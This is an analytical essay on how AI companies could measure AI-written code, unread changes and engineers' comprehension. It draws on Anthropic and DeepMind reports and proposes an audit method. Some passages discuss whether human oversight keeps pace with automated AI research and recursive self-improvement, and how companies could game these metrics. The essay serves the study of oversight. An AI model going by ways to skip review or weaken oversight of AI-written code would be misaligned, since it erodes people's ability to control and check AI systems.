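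A company can inflate its volume with wordy code to look productive, or leave out generated files to look careful. The volume would be easier to interpret if the company also reported the size of its whole codebase at the start and end of each quarter. If it merges 4 million lines in a quarter and the codebase grows by only 500,000, most of the new lines either replaced old ones or didn't last.

### Unread code and critical systems

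Companies can count the changes that no person approved, but approval is weak evidence that anyone read the code. A better figure would come from privately asking the people involved in a random sample of changes whether any of them had read the code. Suppose people approved 90% of changes but nobody read half of those. Then 45% of all changes were approved but unread. If nobody read the other 10% either, 55% of all changes went unread, but a count of unapproved changes would give only 10%.

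The survey would take each engineer a few minutes. Engineers would be less likely to admit they didn't read the code if it could count against them, so the company would have to keep the answers out of performance reviews. Software records of how long a file stays open would be harder to fake, but engineers could leave the file open while they do something else, and many would resent the monitoring.

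Companies have a strong reason to cut the time people spend reading code. The Next Web relates Anthropic's review bottleneck to Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a change takes ten hours to write and two to review, an AI that writes ten times faster cuts the total from 12 hours to three. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the process could be at most six times as fast. To go faster still, the company has to shorten the review or skip it. The portion of code that nobody reads is therefore one of the most useful figures a company could publish, but companies have little reason to publish it voluntarily.

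Reporting critical systems separately would show where a lack of understanding could do the most harm. Drawing up a list of these systems and keeping it current would take judgement but not much time. A company could improve its figure simply by shortening the list, or by moving AI-written code from a critical system into a shared library that isn't on it, so the list should include any code that the critical systems depend on. Publishing the details might help attackers find weak points, but publishing only totals would be much safer.

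### Writing the code and directing the work

Companies could also report who directs the work, which can differ from who writes the code. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, but in August it was "leading" only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. The index grades work by how much of it Claude takes on, and even at the "leads" level a person makes the request and approves the result.

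The two percentages measure different things, so the 54-point gap between them isn't the share of code that Claude wrote under close direction. Suppose a researcher spends a week designing an experiment and then has Claude write the 500 lines of code to run it. Claude's share of the code is 100%, but it has led very little of the work. Claude could also lead a long investigation into a fault and write none of the code, because an engineer types the one-line fix.

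Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index. Models can rate far more work than people have time to, but they may misjudge how much another Claude model contributed. A new rating model could also move the index even if nobody had changed how they work. Anthropic could guard against both problems by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by re-rating an old sample whenever it changes the model.

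Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures in more detail who directs the work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or to the person. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

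On Naur's account, people who make most of the planning decisions should keep part of the theory of their program. But Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, and those can also affect how a program's parts fit together. The study also leaves out automated runs in which no person takes part in the conversation. Anthropic says these runs are a substantial part of Claude Code's use. People probably make fewer of the decisions in them.

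Users who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when Claude rated the user as a novice, and 12 actions and 3,200 words when it rated the user as an expert. The difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and task values. A large amount of AI output can therefore be a sign that the user knows a lot, contrary to the view that a high share of AI-written code signals declining understanding.

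However, people can be experts in a task without understanding the code. Claude rated expertise by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it handles an unusual case wrongly. She counts as an expert even though she may not be able to read the script. In sessions that produced code, managers had verified successes slightly more often than people in software jobs did. A success counted as verified if there was evidence such as passing tests, committed work or the user's confirmation, none of which requires the user to understand the code.

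### What Google's internal assessment found

Google DeepMind assessed the automation of its own AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that research as a whole had not clearly sped up. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives figures from the assessment, which drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but in September engineers handed only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April. People still edited the other roughly 88%, and a person checked every change before release. People also remained essential for choosing research directions,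 designing experiments and diagnosing training problems.

Full delegation therefore grew by more than half in five months. Over roughly the same period, Google's published share of AI-written code hardly changed, going from 75% in April to "more than 75%" in October, although the first figure covers all of Google and the second covers only DeepMind. Delegation is probably a better guide than the share to how much contact engineers have with the code, but it is still a rough one, because an engineer can study a fully delegated change closely, or edit one word of another change and read nothing else.

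DeepMind tracks its models' progress with an index based on 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data are consistent with both a real acceleration and no change. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up the research.

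DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more confident on 30 November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited faster model development to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Google released more models in the intervening weeks, so an acceleration may have begun after the assessment. But the article contains no measurement of one, and an interview about Google's progress against its rivals is weaker evidence than the assessment.

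The blogger thezvi warns in *Gemini 4 Argon* that "holistic" assessments, such as Google's, work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He also complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the report meant.

Neither of DeepMind's two findings is about how well its staff understand their code, and *Comprehension Audits* found no frontier lab that had published a measure of that. Anthropic's ratings of expertise come closer, but they measure what users know about the task.

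### What researchers have asked companies to publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI and the University of Oxford, proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Chan and colleagues argue that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how companies really use AI or whether human oversight can keep pace. The AI-authored share would fit best among their measures of how far automation has gone. Whether people can keep up is a question of oversight, which they propose measuring separately.

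Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a similar lack of data in RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. They found no systematic reporting by frontier labs on the share of work that AI automates, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much AI's ideas improve models. They mention that several labs attribute most of their new code to AI, but only as a sign that AI is automating parts of the research, and they consider it unclear how much this speeds up progress. Even if a lab reported all three measures, readers would not learn what its engineers understand.

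In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a concern that fully automated AI research could leave people less able to understand and control AI. Other observers regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Repeated tests of what researchers know about their own systems would help show which view is closer to the truth.

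### Testing comprehension directly

None of the studies described so far tracks both the AI-written share of a team's code and the team's measured comprehension over time. Oertel and colleagues came closest, with 35 small programs, but tested each person in a single session. A company could run a larger and longer version every quarter.

1. An auditor picks a random sample of changes that the company merged one to three months earlier, with extra ones from critical systems.
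2. For each change, the auditor records the AI-authored share, the number of lines and whether anyone had read the code.
3. The engineer responsible for the change looks for planted errors in a copy of it, without help from AI.
4. The same engineer explains why the code works the way it does, and what would have to change to meet a realistic new request.
5. An equally experienced engineer from another team does the same tasks.
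6. Graders who don't know the AI-authored share mark the answers.

Remembering the exact wording may have helped Oertel's participants, and the delay reduces that advantage. The tasks in step 4 follow Naur's account of what it means to understand a program. The outsider's score in step 5 is a baseline for general skill. If the responsible engineer scores 80 and the outsider 75, knowing this particular code added only five points.

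If the responsible engineer explains a change badly or has left, the team could nominate a colleague to explain it, since Storey's definition of cognitive debt is about what the whole team knows. The company could report the portion of changes that nobody on the team could explain. Unlike the AI-authored share, this figure would rise if the only engineers who understood a system resigned.

After several quarters, the auditor could test the share as a proxy with a simple model:

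score = team effect + quarter effect + β × share

The score is a team's average in one quarter, and the share is the percentage of its sampled changes written by AI. The team effect accounts for lasting differences between teams, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that affects every team at once, such as a new AI model. The coefficient β is the change in the score when a team's share rises by one percentage point. If β were −0.1, a rise in the share from 25% to 75% would go with a five-point fall in the score.

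Even a clear link of that kind wouldn't make the share a good proxy. If the correlation between share and score were −0.2, the share would account for only 4% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). The auditor could then add volume and the unread portion to the model. If β fell to nearly zero, the share would add little information beyond those two figures.

The results wouldn't prove that AI caused a loss of understanding, because teams that know their code less well may hand more of it to AI. The share could still be a useful proxy in that case. To find the cause, the company would have to choose at random which teams write certain changes by hand.

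The sample would have to be fairly large. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, testing 100 changes a quarter gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points for the difference between two quarters. That sample would probably be too small to detect the 4.3-point fall that the earlier model gave for engineers who work closely with a chat. With 400 changes a quarter, the margin is about 2.8 points and the test would usually detect the fall. Testing several changes from the same team would make the results less precise, because their scores tend to be similar.

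Testing one change takes four hours if each of the two engineers needs an hour and preparing and marking the tasks takes another two, so 400 changes take 1,600 hours. That is 0.07% of engineers' time at a company with 5,000 engineers who each work 450 hours a quarter, but 7% at a company with 50. Small companies would therefore have to test fewer changes and combine the results over a year or more.

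A company could improve its score by planting easy errors or leaving out changes whose authors have left, so an outsider should choose the sample and the tasks. Engineers who knew which change they would be tested on might also study it just before the test. Otherwise, they would have to study all their recent code, which would improve their understanding as well as their scores. Anthropic already matches merged lines to Claude, so it has the attribution data for such a study and would mainly have to add the tests.
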